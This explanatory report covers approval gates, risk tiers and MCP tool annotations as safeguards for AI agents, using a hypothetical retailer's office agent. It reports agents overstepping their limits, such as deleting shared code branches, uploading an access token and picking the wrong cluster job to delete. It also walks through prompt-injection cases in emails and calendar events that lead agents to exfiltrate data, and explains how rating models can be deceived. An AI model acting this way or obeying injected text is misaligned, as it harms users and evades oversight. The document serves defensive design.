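# Human approval as a safeguard for AI agent tools: risk tiers, approval gates and risk scores

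## Agents, tool calls and permission prompts

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that carries out a task by choosing and making tool calls over several steps. A tool call is a request to run a named function with particular arguments, such as searching a mailbox for a name or sending a message to an address. Because an agent can move money or delete files itself, rather than only producing text for a person to act on, its mistakes may take effect before anyone sees them.

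Human approval is a common safeguard against harmful tool calls. At an approval gate, the software that runs the agent holds a call until an authorised person permits it. The person usually sees a permission prompt, a small dialog that shows the call and offers options to approve or reject it. Another common safeguard is to sort tools into risk tiers, which are labels such as low, medium or high for the harm a tool or call could do. An organisation can combine the two, so that the tier determines whether a call needs approval.

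### From request to effect

*Trustworthy agents*, by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes an agent as working in a loop. The model makes a plan, takes a step, looks at the result and revises, until it finishes or has to consult a person. The steps are tool calls.

In a hypothetical example, an office agent at a small retailer has tools for six tasks: searching mail, reading files, drafting email, sending email, issuing refunds and running shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system). An employee writes that Ms Okafor's lamp arrived broken and asks the agent to refund her and let her know.

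The software sends the model this message and a list of the six tools with the arguments each one takes. The model replies with a structured request to run the mail search with the words "Okafor lamp". According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." The software reads the request, runs the search and sends the results back to the model, which then makes its next request, perhaps to read the file with the refund policy. This repeats as long as the model's replies include a signal that it has stopped to use a tool.

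On the third or fourth round, the model outputs a request to refund 80 dollars for order 4471. The request is only text, and the money moves only when the software passes it to the payment system. An approval gate comes between the request and that step. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) calls the software around the model a harness and lists what it may apply before a tool executes: permission checks, policy rules, validation of the arguments, or a human gate.

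OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains how approval works in the company's toolkit for building agents. Its example is a customer-support agent with a function for cancelling orders, which the developer has marked as needing approval. When the model requests a cancellation, the run records an interruption instead of executing the function. The application receives the pending call and a saved state, approves or rejects the call, and resumes the same run from where it stopped. If the approver is unavailable, the application can store the state and resume later. The toolkit pauses the run, but the developer has to add the step where a person reviews the call. The sample code prints a line saying that the call requires approval and then approves it automatically.

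Permission prompts vary. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, shows a prompt with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and four options. The user can approve the command once, approve it and create an allow rule (a standing permission that lets matching calls run without a prompt), switch to a mode in which a classifier reviews actions instead, or refuse. If the user adds a comment when refusing, the model receives it as the reason and the agent continues the task. Refusing without a comment in the main conversation ends the agent's turn.

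Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules. Written instructions influence what the model tries to do, but they do not change what the software allows. Other products have relied on the model to request approval. OpenAI trained the model behind Operator, a web-browsing agent released as a research preview in January 2025, to produce a confirmation question before finishing actions that affect the outside world. After drafting an email, for example, Operator would write, "Would you like me to send it?" This safeguard works only if the model produces the question, and whatever causes the model to take a wrong action may also prevent the question from appearing. A gate in the software does not have this weakness, provided that it stops the right calls.

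Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers. The application usually learns of a call to one of these tools after it has finished, too late to ask for approval. The developer must therefore decide in advance whether to enable the tool at all, rather than approve each call.

### Where the harm comes from

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the agent, sorts the dangers by whether the problem lies with the user, the model or the website. The same categories apply to other agents if "website" is taken to include any text the agent reads.

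The user may ask for something harmful. OpenAI's example is a request to order a regulated chemical to a home address. Somebody at the retailer could also tell the office agent to send every customer a fake invoice. A permission prompt does little to prevent this if the same user answers it, because the user wants the call to go through. OpenAI addressed this kind of harm by training the model to refuse, blocking certain websites and monitoring for abuse.

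The model can also make mistakes when the user means well. OpenAI ran Operator's model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled everyday tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The mix of minor and more serious errors is informative, but the sample is small and the model is old, so the error rate should not be applied to current agents.

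Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases from its own staff's use of Claude Code. In one, an agent deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic separates two patterns. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test copy. In overeager behaviour, the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would have allowed. When one user said "cancel my job", the agent looked through the jobs on the cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. Such a call is hard for an approver to judge because it looks like sensible progress on the task. Anthropic also lists a model that pursues a goal of its own, which can be grouped with the other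 two as a model going wrong, whatever the cause.

The third source is hostile text. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, file or message, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. In an example from OpenAI, an email titled "Instructions for OpenAI Operator: Open this email immediately" directs the agent to a survey. The office agent reads mail from strangers, and one of those messages could tell it to forward a folder of invoices or refund an order that never existed. OpenAI tested Operator's model on 31 scenarios and found it susceptible in 62% of them without safeguards and in 23% after its final training. OpenAI built the set from scenarios that had fooled earlier versions, so these are not rates for ordinary browsing.

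An approver looking at one refund cannot always tell these sources apart, because the wrong customer's order number and an attacker's order number can look alike in a dialog. In either case, the immediate remedy is to refuse the call.

### Exposure, inherent risk and residual risk

To say whether approval helps, one needs a quantity for it to reduce. Exposure is the expected harm from an agent's calls: multiply the probability of each harmful outcome by its severity, and add up the products. With *p* for probability and *s* for severity,

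exposure = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*s*ₙ

In its December 2025 guidance on cybersecurity risk, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the word in much the same way, to mean the combination of likelihood and impact. NIST notes that other frameworks call this the level of risk.

Inherent risk is the risk before the organisation does anything about it, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. Suppose, with invented figures, that the office agent makes 1,000 refund calls in an average month with no safeguard in place. Ten of them go to the wrong customer and cost 200 dollars each. One comes from an injected instruction and costs 3,000 dollars. The inherent risk is then 10 × 200 + 1 × 3,000 = 5,000 dollars a month, or 5 dollars a call.

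Suppose a clerk now has to approve every refund. The clerk refuses eight of the ten misdirected refunds but approves the injected one because it looks like an ordinary large refund. The residual exposure is 2 × 200 + 3,000 = 3,400 dollars. If a different clerk misses all ten misdirected refunds and refuses only the injected one, the residual exposure is 10 × 200 = 2,000 dollars. The second clerk removed more exposure by stopping one bad call than the first did by stopping eight, so the number of refusals is a poor measure of what approval achieves.

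The figure for inherent risk is partly hypothetical, since hardly any organisation starts with no controls. NIST itself mostly works with "current risk", meaning risk that somebody has already partly dealt with. If the payment system rejects any refund above 500 dollars, whether the 3,000-dollar loss counts as part of the refund tool's inherent risk depends on whether the assessor ignores the cap. Refund losses can at least be measured in dollars, but nobody can put an exact figure on the harm from sending a customer's medical letter to a stranger, or say exactly how often an agent will do it. This is one reason organisations use grades such as low, medium and high.

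### How common approval is

Permission prompts are common in commercial agents. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production systems as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Cursor and Devin. Fifteen (71%) had runtime approval, in which the user allows or rejects an operation while the agent is working. Sixteen let someone set boundaries, such as which folders or network addresses the agent may reach, and 14 let someone write rules for the agent's behaviour. Every system had at least one of these three controls.

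These counts rest on public documents, engineering blogs and incident reports, so they miss what companies keep private. Wang and colleagues also picked widely used products, so the 71% figure may not hold for agents that companies build for their own use. More importantly, the figure is the share of products that have a prompt somewhere and does not measure how often the prompt appears. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets operations run freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and asks for approval before one crosses the boundary. Cursor and GitHub's Copilot CLI are also among the 15, and each has a mode that skips the prompts.

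An earlier survey, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), found similar unevenness across 30 agents at the end of 2025. Three command-line agents required confirmation for sensitive operations such as file edits and commands. Four browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Two others, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave the user no way to step in once a task had begun. On six business platforms, an event such as a new email could start an agent that then worked with no person involved. An office agent set up that way could still have an approval gate, but nobody would be at the screen when the request appeared.

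There is less data on how people use agents than on product features. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions with its models. According to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, a vendor's summary of that study, 73% of agent actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible. "In some way" might include a person who only watches the agent work.

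An approval gate no longer always involves a person. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. By September, *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, listed a model-based reviewer among the permission layers of both Claude Code and Codex. This kind of reviewer allows or blocks calls in place of a person, or before a person sees them. Both products also use other layers, such as fixed rules, so the April statement is not clearly false today, but "runtime approval" is now a less reliable sign that a person reviewed the call.

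The Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, states in its July 2026 version that there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny a tool call. In such specifications, the capitalised word marks a strong recommendation rather than a requirement. The protocol also does not prescribe how the user takes part.

So the retailer has to decide for itself which of the six tools should wait for a person's approval, and what about a call should trigger the wait. It also has to work out how much exposure approval removes, given that people who answer many requests pay less attention to each (approval fatigue). If it gives every tool a risk score, it must decide whether the score for refunds should come down because a clerk approves each one.

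## What a risk tier measures

The retailer could sort the office agent's six tools into low, medium and high risk tiers in an afternoon. The tiers are more useful the better they track exposure, but most of the usual criteria track only severity.

### The usual criteria

Most schemes first classify a tool by whether it only reads or can also change something. A mailbox search leaves the mailbox unchanged, while a refund moves money. Read-only access therefore limits the harm a tool does directly. But reading a file copies its contents into the model's context, and a later call can send them elsewhere. The file may also contain an injected instruction that makes a harmful next call more likely.

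Reversibility lowers the severity of wrong calls without making them rarer, because a mistake that can be undone does less harm once somebody notices it. If deleted files sit in a recycle bin for 30 days, a mistaken deletion does little harm when someone notices within a week that the file is gone, and a great deal when nobody looks until day 31. Whether a call is reversible therefore depends partly on how closely the office watches its records.

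A tool's permissions limit how severe the damage from a call can be. A file reader can do little damage if it can open only one folder of product photos, but a lot if it has access to payroll. Broad permissions also affect likelihood somewhat, because they give a call more ways to go wrong. The money at stake is the simplest criterion for severity, though it depends more on the call than on the tool, since the same refund tool can issue $8 or $8,000.

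Letting a tool send information outside the organisation raises the severity of possible harm, because nobody can take back an email to a stranger. Harm also becomes more likely if the tool can receive information from outside, because strangers can then put text in front of the agent.

Much of the likelihood depends on factors that cannot be recorded in a tool's label, such as how capable the model is and how clearly the employee worded the request. A better model might halve the rate of misdirected refunds without changing any of the five criteria.

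Tiers can therefore differ from a ranking by exposure. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool for deleting customer records goes wrong once in 10,000 calls and each error costs 20,000 dollars, while an email tool goes wrong once in 100 calls and each error costs 200 dollars. Both have an exposure of 2 dollars a call, yet most raters would put the deletion tool in a higher tier. They have some reason to, since a small firm can absorb a hundred losses of 200 dollars more easily than one of 20,000, and the error rates are guesses anyway. But if the agent sends fifty emails for every record it deletes, the email tool creates fifty times as much monthly exposure as the deletion tool, despite its lower tier.

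### OpenAI's low, medium and high

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises developers to rate each tool's risk as low, medium or high. It suggests four factors: read-only or write access, reversibility, the account permissions the tool requires, and financial impact. The rating then triggers an automatic step, such as a pause for further checks before a high-risk function runs, or a handover to a person. The guide gives no cut-off points and no rule for combining the factors, so two developers who follow it could still disagree about how to rate an irreversible tool that moves no money.

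All four factors mainly concern severity. None covers whether outsiders can reach the agent through the tool, although OpenAI offers the four as examples, not a complete list. On these factors alone, a tool that searches a mailbox full of strangers' messages could get the same low rating as one that reads the staff holiday calendar.

OpenAI's guide accounts for likelihood elsewhere, where it recommends human oversight of sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". A payment tool could therefore keep its high rating even as oversight is relaxed, because the rating reflects how much a bad payment would cost, while the oversight also depends on how often the agent makes one. OpenAI's examples of high-risk actions are cancelling orders, making payments and authorising large refunds. Any scheme that rates whole tools has difficulty separating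 large refunds from small ones, because the amount appears only in the arguments of the call.

### The four MCP annotations

A developer who writes all of an agent's tools can rate them from direct knowledge. Many agents also use tools that other people wrote, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the software on the agent's side that lists and calls them. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach four yes-or-no labels, called annotations, to each tool. The Model Context Protocol blog (2026) gives each annotation's meaning and default, with an example of what a client might do with it.

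| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | Possible use by a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not change its environment | false | If true, skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, not only add | true | If true, show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | false | If true, retry after a failure |
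| openWorldHint | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside entities | true | If true, check the output for untrusted text |

A client that follows the MCP defaults assumes that an unlabelled tool can modify or delete data, do further damage if run again, and interact with outside systems. Suppose a server's author forgets to label two tools, one that lists contacts and one that deletes them. The client asks before running either, and the user wastes a few seconds approving the list. If the defaults were reversed, the client would run both without asking, and the user might lose the contacts.

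This caution causes problems when few developers label their tools. StackOne's *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026), a software vendor's release note, states that when a harmless tool and a dangerous one look identical, the user must either approve everything or block every write. A contributor, olaservo (2026), reported in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* that even an official example server for the protocol had annotations on only one of its 18 tools. The maintainers merged the fix in May 2026.

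Even if every tool were fully labelled, the hints would not cover money or permissions, and "destructive" is narrower than "harmful". Issuing a refund and sending an email both add something and delete nothing, so a careful author could mark both as non-destructive. Both also write data, reach outsiders and have further effects when repeated, so they would have the same four values. A client that retries a refund after a lost connection, for example, may pay the customer twice. Examples from Nuxt, a web-development toolkit, label deletion as destructive but idempotent, because deleting a record twice has the same result as deleting it once.

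Tool authors also interpret openWorldHint differently. Outreach, which makes sales software, sets it to true on all its tools because they all contact the company's own servers. Nuxt's examples set it to false for tools that create, update and delete records. Both readings are possible because "outside" can mean outside the company network or outside the local machine. For the office agent, though, only this hint distinguishes drafting an email from sending one, and marking every tool open-world would remove that distinction.

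### Why a client should distrust the hints

A server can annotate a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification page, therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the C# toolkit's documentation, adds that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from an untrusted server.

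Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered when reviewing the original proposal how a client could use a flag it cannot trust. Basil Hosmer argued in the same discussion that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

Even an untrusted hint has some value when it urges caution. If an unknown server labels a tool destructive, acting on that label adds only the delay of an extra prompt, whereas trusting a "read-only" label from the same server can lead to serious harm. But the defaults already assume the worst, so a cautious label adds little to what a careful client would do without it.

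Trust can come from knowing who runs the server, as when a company builds its own. Stacklok (2026), which sells software for managing MCP servers, suggests that a curated registry could also check each server's source code to confirm that its labels match what the tools do. This would catch false labels and some honest errors, but it would not stop an injected message from steering the agent into misusing a correctly labelled tool. As of March 2026, most clients treated any server the user had installed as trusted, according to the Model Context Protocol blog.

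### Proposals for more labels

By March 2026, contributors had filed five formal proposals for new annotations or closely related features. The most developed, SEP-1913, came from people at GitHub and OpenAI who had found gaps while using MCP in production. kapil8811's trial implementation, *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, lets a server declare how sensitive its data is (health records or credentials, for example), where inputs and outputs go, and how severe the outcome could be. Declaring severity would bring MCP closer to an explicit risk tier. Other proposals would mark secrets or unsafe output.

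An interest group formed in April to consider the proposals together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* identified six proposals, put four on the agenda, and allowed the group to recommend changes but not make them. All four were drafts, meaning each had a sponsor and was under informal review.

None of the four proposals has entered the standard. The July 2026 release added no tool annotations, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), and the protocol's late-November index of proposals lists none of the four as accepted or final. The November roadmap of the Model Context Protocol (2026), which schedules the next release for 30 March 2027, does not include new tool annotations among its priorities. It does mention annotations on content, which mark its intended audience and priority, but part of that discussion is about whether to keep them. Work outside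 the roadmap can still get into a release, though it waits longer and is harder to get accepted. For now, a client that wants a richer set of labels has to get them from outside the standard.

### Rating the tool, the call or the sequence

A tool's risk label has to cover everything the tool can do. This works for a calendar reader but not for a shell, which can list a folder or erase a disk. Database tools have the same problem. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* lists examples for a single query tool that include creating a dataset, deleting one customer's row and dropping a whole table. Rating the tool by its worst case gives every harmless query the same high-risk label as a deletion, while rating it by its typical query understates the risk of dropping a table.

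Rating each call with its arguments avoids this when the arguments are informative. In *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), Sam Morrow of GitHub, who also helps lead the interest group, proposed a way to do it in MCP. His example is a file management tool that must be labelled destructive even though some of its operations only read. Under the proposal, the client would send the server the tool's name and intended arguments before making the call, and the server would return labels for that operation, such as read-only for a read and destructive for a delete. The worst-case label would remain as a fallback. Besides cutting needless prompts, Morrow hopes to stop models from avoiding useful tools because of a "destructive" label.

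The server still supplies the answer, so an untrusted server can give a false one about a call as easily as about a tool. For a shell, the argument is also a program. A rater can recognise a command that lists a folder, but can tell little about a command that runs a script called "cleanup" without reading the script, which may download and run something else. No general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do. Call-level rating suits a refund tool, where the amount is a number in a named field, much better than it suits a shell.

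Some calls are even harder to rate because the risk depends on facts that are not in the arguments. Programmers use the command git push to upload their changes to a shared repository. Pushing to a private repository is routine, but pushing the same files to a public one may publish a customer list. The command can be identical in both cases, since it usually refers to the repository by a nickname whose address is stored in a settings file. Rating the push requires looking up the address, finding out whether the repository is public, and checking what the files contain. The rating can also change afterwards if somebody makes a private repository public.

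Morrow describes a related problem with GitHub's permissions. A tool that can read both public and private repositories must request access to both, even when the user wants only public data. Reading from a public repository is less sensitive than reading from a private one, but pushing to a public repository is more dangerous. A label such as "touches public repositories" would therefore not be enough to set the tier, which also depends on whether the tool reads or pushes data.

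Other harms come from calls that look acceptable one at a time. The programmer and writer Simon Willison calls three capabilities that together allow data theft the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The office agent has all three with only two tools, because the mailbox contains both private data and strangers' messages. An attacker can email the retailer instructions to look up recent invoices and send them to an outside address, and the agent can find that email during an ordinary search. If the agent follows the instructions, it makes two searches and sends one email, as it does on a normal morning.

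Researchers demonstrated an attack that combined a malicious description in a Google Calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The Model Context Protocol blog concludes that risk depends on all the tools and data in use in a session, because people routinely combine tools from several servers. A tool's author therefore cannot know what else will be connected.

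One remedy is for the software to mark a session as tainted once the agent has read untrusted text, and to put any later call that could send data out into a higher tier. But an office agent reads strangers' mail in almost every task, so almost every session would be tainted. A strict rule that blocked outgoing messages from any session in which the agent had read private data would stop it from telling Ms Okafor about her refund, because it had to search the mailbox to find her complaint. A finer rule might raise the tier only when the recipient is new, or when the message contains text from a file unrelated to the request. For that, the software would need to track where each piece of data came from, which SEP-1913 attempts with markers that stay with sensitive results as they pass through later calls.

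A series of refunds can also carry more risk than any single refund in it. If the retailer treated refunds above 500 dollars as high-risk calls and smaller ones as medium, ten refunds of 450 dollars to the same account would each be rated medium, even though they total 4,500 dollars. A running total per customer would catch this pattern, which a tier for each call would miss.

### Tiers for the office agent

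Suppose two careful people at the retailer rate the six tools. Rater A considers each tool alone and ignores existing safeguards. Rater B considers the tools in combination and counts those safeguards, including the payment system's $500 cap on refunds.

| Tool | Rater A | Rater B | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail | Low | Medium | B counts injected text and private details that another tool could send |
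| Read files | Low | Medium | B counts what another tool could do with the contents |
| Draft email | Low | Low | Nothing leaves the office until somebody sends it |
| Send email | Medium | High | B assumes the agent has private data to send |
| Issue refunds | High | Medium | B counts the cap |
| Run shell commands | High | High | One tool can read, delete and send |

The raters agree on only two of the six tools, though both understand how all six work. They agree about the shell partly because it runs on an ordinary office computer. If it ran in a sandbox with no network connection, Rater B might lower it to medium. A third person could rank email above refunds, even with no cap on refunds, because the retailer can cover a lost refund but cannot undo the disclosure of a customer's medical letter. The criteria include no rule for weighing money against privacy, so someone at the retailer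 has to choose one.

The retailer adopts Rater A's tiers, which keep the harm a tool could do separate from the safeguards around it. The retailer can therefore change the cap without rating the tools again, and nobody counts the cap twice. However, Rater A put sending email in the medium tier, which is too low when the agent has just read a stranger's message, so the retailer needs a separate rule for sequences of tool calls.

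### Who assigns the tier

A tool's author knows what its code does but little about where people will use it. The person who wrote the file reader cannot tell whether the retailer will use it on product photos or payroll. Authors also have an incentive to understate risk, since a tool that triggers fewer prompts is more pleasant to use. Automation can make labels more consistent. StackOne, for example, gives each action a declared effect (read, write, delete, search or execute) and computes the annotations from that. But a wrong declaration still produces a wrong label, and "write" covers actions with different risks, such as saving a draft and issuing a refund.

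An administrator knows the data, the money and the other tools, but usually has not read the code and may go by a tool's name and description. Administrators also tend to rate at a coarser level. Stanford's guidance on AI agents, *Know Your Risks*, assigns low, moderate or high to a whole AI system. The low tier covers systems that can only search, retrieve, summarise and cite, while the high tier includes systems that can take actions that are hard to reverse. The office agent would be a single high-risk system, which is a reasonable warning but does not distinguish a mail search from a refund. Stanford partly makes up for this with a separate list of actions that need human approval whatever the tier, including external communications, spending and deletions.

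Stanford's high tier also includes systems that can work with some autonomy across important records "without human oversight". This makes the tier depend on a safeguard, as Rater B's did, so adding oversight might lower the tier even though the tools could still do the same damage.

An administrator's ratings also go out of date. Stanford requires an update whenever a system's capabilities change, but an MCP server may add or alter tools after the administrator has reviewed it. The protocol lets a server notify clients that its tool list has changed, but somebody still has to rate the new list.

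A model can rate each call as it happens, using the arguments and the preceding steps, so it could in principle notice that an email would send invoices to an address that first appeared in a stranger's message. But the rating model shares the agent's weakness, because language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. An injected note that the finance director has already cleared the transfer might deceive both the rating model and the agent. Withholding the stranger's message from the rating model would protect it from that note but would also hide where the address came from. A model's ratings may also vary between near-identical calls, which makes them hard for an administrator to check. It is safer to let the model raise a tier that the administrator has set but never lower it, because a deceived model could then fail to add protection but could not remove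 any.

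## Approval gates and how a tier sets the default

The retailer has assigned each of the six tools a tier. It must now decide whether the software runs a call in each tier (allow), holds it for a person to approve (ask) or blocks it (deny). The default approval rule is the one that applies when nobody has set another. "Ask" is the hardest to get right because a prompt can look like an approval gate without being able to stop the call.

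### What makes a prompt a real gate

The approval prompt has to appear before the action takes effect, but not much earlier. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers whose agents operate a screen, recommends that the agent finish all the safe work and ask immediately before the risky step. If the office agent asked at the start of its task whether it could refund Ms Okafor, the employee would be approving a refund that had no order number or amount yet. OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a web form as sending it, so the agent has to ask before typing it.

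Software outside the model has to enforce the wait for approval, as with Claude Code's permission rules. *Secure agent tool usage*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, recommends a gateway program that sits between the agent and its tools and checks every call against a written policy. On AWS's five-level maturity scale, leaving authorisation to the agent is level one, and a human checkpoint for high-risk changes appears only at level four.

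An approval also has to be limited to specific calls. Permission to refund 80 dollars on order 4471 should not let the agent refund 800 dollars, or refund order 4417. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines an approved action by its tool and its exact object, item and payment arguments. It also attaches conditions to the approval, since a newly disclosed price may call for a new decision. The action that runs can differ from the one a person approved, and Deng and colleagues found public workflows that performed an action after the person had rejected it.

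A person can approve the exact arguments of several calls in one prompt. Under OpenAI's guide, an agent can group several imminent, well-defined actions into one confirmation, so a single prompt could cover three refunds, each with a specified order number and amount. "Refund everyone who complains today" would not qualify, because the orders and amounts are not yet known.

The approver needs the authority to permit the action. An employee who answers customers' mail, for example, may have no right to pay out the shop's money. Text that the agent reads has no authority. Under OpenAI's guide, only the user's own instructions count as permission. A sentence in an email or a PDF does not, even if the user pasted it into the conversation.

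The approver also needs a way to refuse and enough information to decide whether to. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lists what a reviewer should see: a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the run. The agent's reasoning is the least trustworthy of these, because a model that has followed an injected instruction may still plausibly explain why the refund is due. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, before ChatGPT shares sensitive information, it explains what it will share, where the information will go and why. The destination is probably the most useful of those facts, because an approver can spot a wrong address more easily than a wrong reason.

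Refusing a tool call blocks only that call, and the agent still has its goal. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* says that when a user rejects a call on GitLab, a platform where programmers store and change code, the agent receives a signal and may stop or try another approach. A gate on a refund tool achieves little if the office agent can still reach the payment system through the shell after a clerk refuses the refund, so the gate has to cover other routes to the same effect.

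An unanswered request must not count as approval. If the clerk is away, the refund should wait or lapse. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default. For a refund, the safe default is to keep the money. For a bank's agent that blocks stolen cards, doing nothing may be the dangerous choice, but the bank can allow card blocking in advance instead of treating an unanswered prompt as consent.

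According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code follows the same principle when a program starts it with no person present. In recent versions, if nobody has set a permission mode, the software denies any call that needs approval unless an allow rule or the developer's own code approves it. Technical failures need similar treatment. In GitLab's system, the agent gets no tools if the service that looks up the rules keeps failing.

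### Notices, supervision and standing grants

Several other arrangements involve a person without meeting these conditions. They can be useful, but a retailer that counted them as approval would overestimate its protection.

With a notification, the agent acts and a person hears about it. If the office agent refunds the wrong order, the notice helps only as far as the retailer can get the money back.

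In live supervision, a person watches the screen while the agent works. Operator, OpenAI's early browsing agent, had a "watch mode" for certain websites, such as email services, where mistakes could do more harm. It paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. This made it likely that someone was present, but an action still went ahead unless that person stopped it in time.

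A person can also approve a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a proposal, and it normally cannot edit the source code until the user approves. At the same prompt, the user chooses whether to approve later edits one by one or let them run with less supervision. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of individual permission requests. This does not prove that people read plans more carefully, since most single commands are routine and a proposal invites changes. A plan shows the purpose of the work, which a single command often hides, but it leaves out the arguments of the tool calls. For example, a plan to "refund the customers whose lamps arrived broken" does not list the order numbers.

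A standing grant covers calls that the agent has not made yet. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, written for a browser extension, distinguishes "Allow this action", which covers one action, from "Always allow actions on this site", which lets the agent continue there without asking. Other standing grants last for a session. In both cases, a person approves a category of calls in advance, and later calls in that category go ahead without another approval.

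Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards suits work that is easy to undo. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent edits files in its working folder without asking for approval, and the user reviews the changes later. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files, so they can restore a bad edit. A retailer that reviews emails the morning after they are sent can only apologize to customers for any mistakes.

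### Software that waits and models that ask

Operator relied on its model to ask for confirmation, so nothing blocked an action if the model failed to ask. The original model asked in 92% of the test cases that called for confirmation. OpenAI kept this approach when it replaced the model in May 2025, and its *o3 CUA system card* (2025) describes extra training data meant to teach the new model when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse.

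Involving the model still makes sense, because a gate in software works only if the software can recognise the action. When the office agent calls the refund tool, the software can read the tool's name and the amount. An agent that operates a screen produces clicks, keystrokes and scrolling, and the click that buys a sofa has the same form as the click that closes an advertisement. Telling them apart requires interpreting the page, and in Operator the model did most of the interpreting.

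OpenAI's documentation for Codex, its coding agent, lists three common approval policies. Under "untrusted", Codex asks before it runs any command outside a trusted set. Under "on-request", it asks only when it needs to go beyond its sandbox. Under "never", it does not stop to ask. With "on-request", the sandbox enforces the boundary, so the agent cannot cross it merely because the model fails to ask.

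Better training reduces the number of calls that a gate needs to stop. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the model, tested in realistic browsing and office settings, was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions such as unauthorised transactions. This lowers risk even where no approval prompt appears, but a gate is still needed to stop the unauthorised calls that remain.

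Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode will block attempts to upload changes. The software doesn't store this limit as a rule, so the classifier has to find it in the conversation at each check. The limit can be lost if the software condenses a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic advises anyone who wants a guarantee to add a deny rule, which blocks matching calls in every mode, including the one that skips prompts.

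### GitLab's read, write and delete categories

GitLab sorts its agents' tools into three categories. Read tools retrieve or display information, write tools create or change something, and delete tools remove something. An administrator can set each tool to Always Allow, Always Ask or Always Deny. Otherwise, a default matrix allows reads and requires approval for writes and deletions.

The three categories therefore have only two defaults. Unless an administrator changes a tool's setting, deleting a resource gets the same prompt as editing one, and no category is denied by default. When an administrator denies a tool, the agent never sees it, so the user doesn't have to refuse the same call repeatedly.

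According to GitLab's release notes, an agent approved for a project could use any of its tools, including destructive ones, before GitLab introduced these rules as a beta in version 19.1. The owner of a group of projects sets rules for the whole group, and a project's maintainers can make them stricter for that project but cannot loosen them.

GitLab's documentation is less clear about tools for which nobody has set a rule. It lists the default matrix as the final fallback, but also states that a tool with no rule at any level defaults to Always Allow. These statements conflict for tools that write or delete. An administrator can avoid the ambiguity by setting a rule explicitly.

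The rules also protect only the places where GitLab enforces them. A later version of GitLab's *Agent tool governance* warns that the three modes have no effect on agents running in CI/CD runners, the machines that build and test code automatically. The bug report *Governance tool rules (Ai::ToolRule) are not applied to Duo Agent Platform* describes a similar gap in sessions that programmers start from a command line or code editor. In the reported test, the user still got a prompt after an administrator had chosen Allow, an annoyance that is less serious than the harm an ignored Deny could cause.

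By December 2026, GitLab had built enforcement for those local sessions and was preparing to switch it on for one group of customers at a time. According to GitLab's *duo_workflow_local_tool_governance*, the engineering ticket for the rollout, local sessions will then allow read-only tools and ask for approval before using any other tool, even where nobody has set a rule. One unfinished item on the ticket concerns a way a tool could still be approved automatically even when an administrator has set it to "ask".

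### AWS's autonomous, notify and approve tiers

AWS sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, so the agent performs them on its own. Notify actions are medium-risk and proceed, but an operator is notified. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible and wait for a person to approve them. AWS advises developers to write the tiers as policies in Cedar, a language for access rules, so that the gateway applies them before the agent can act.

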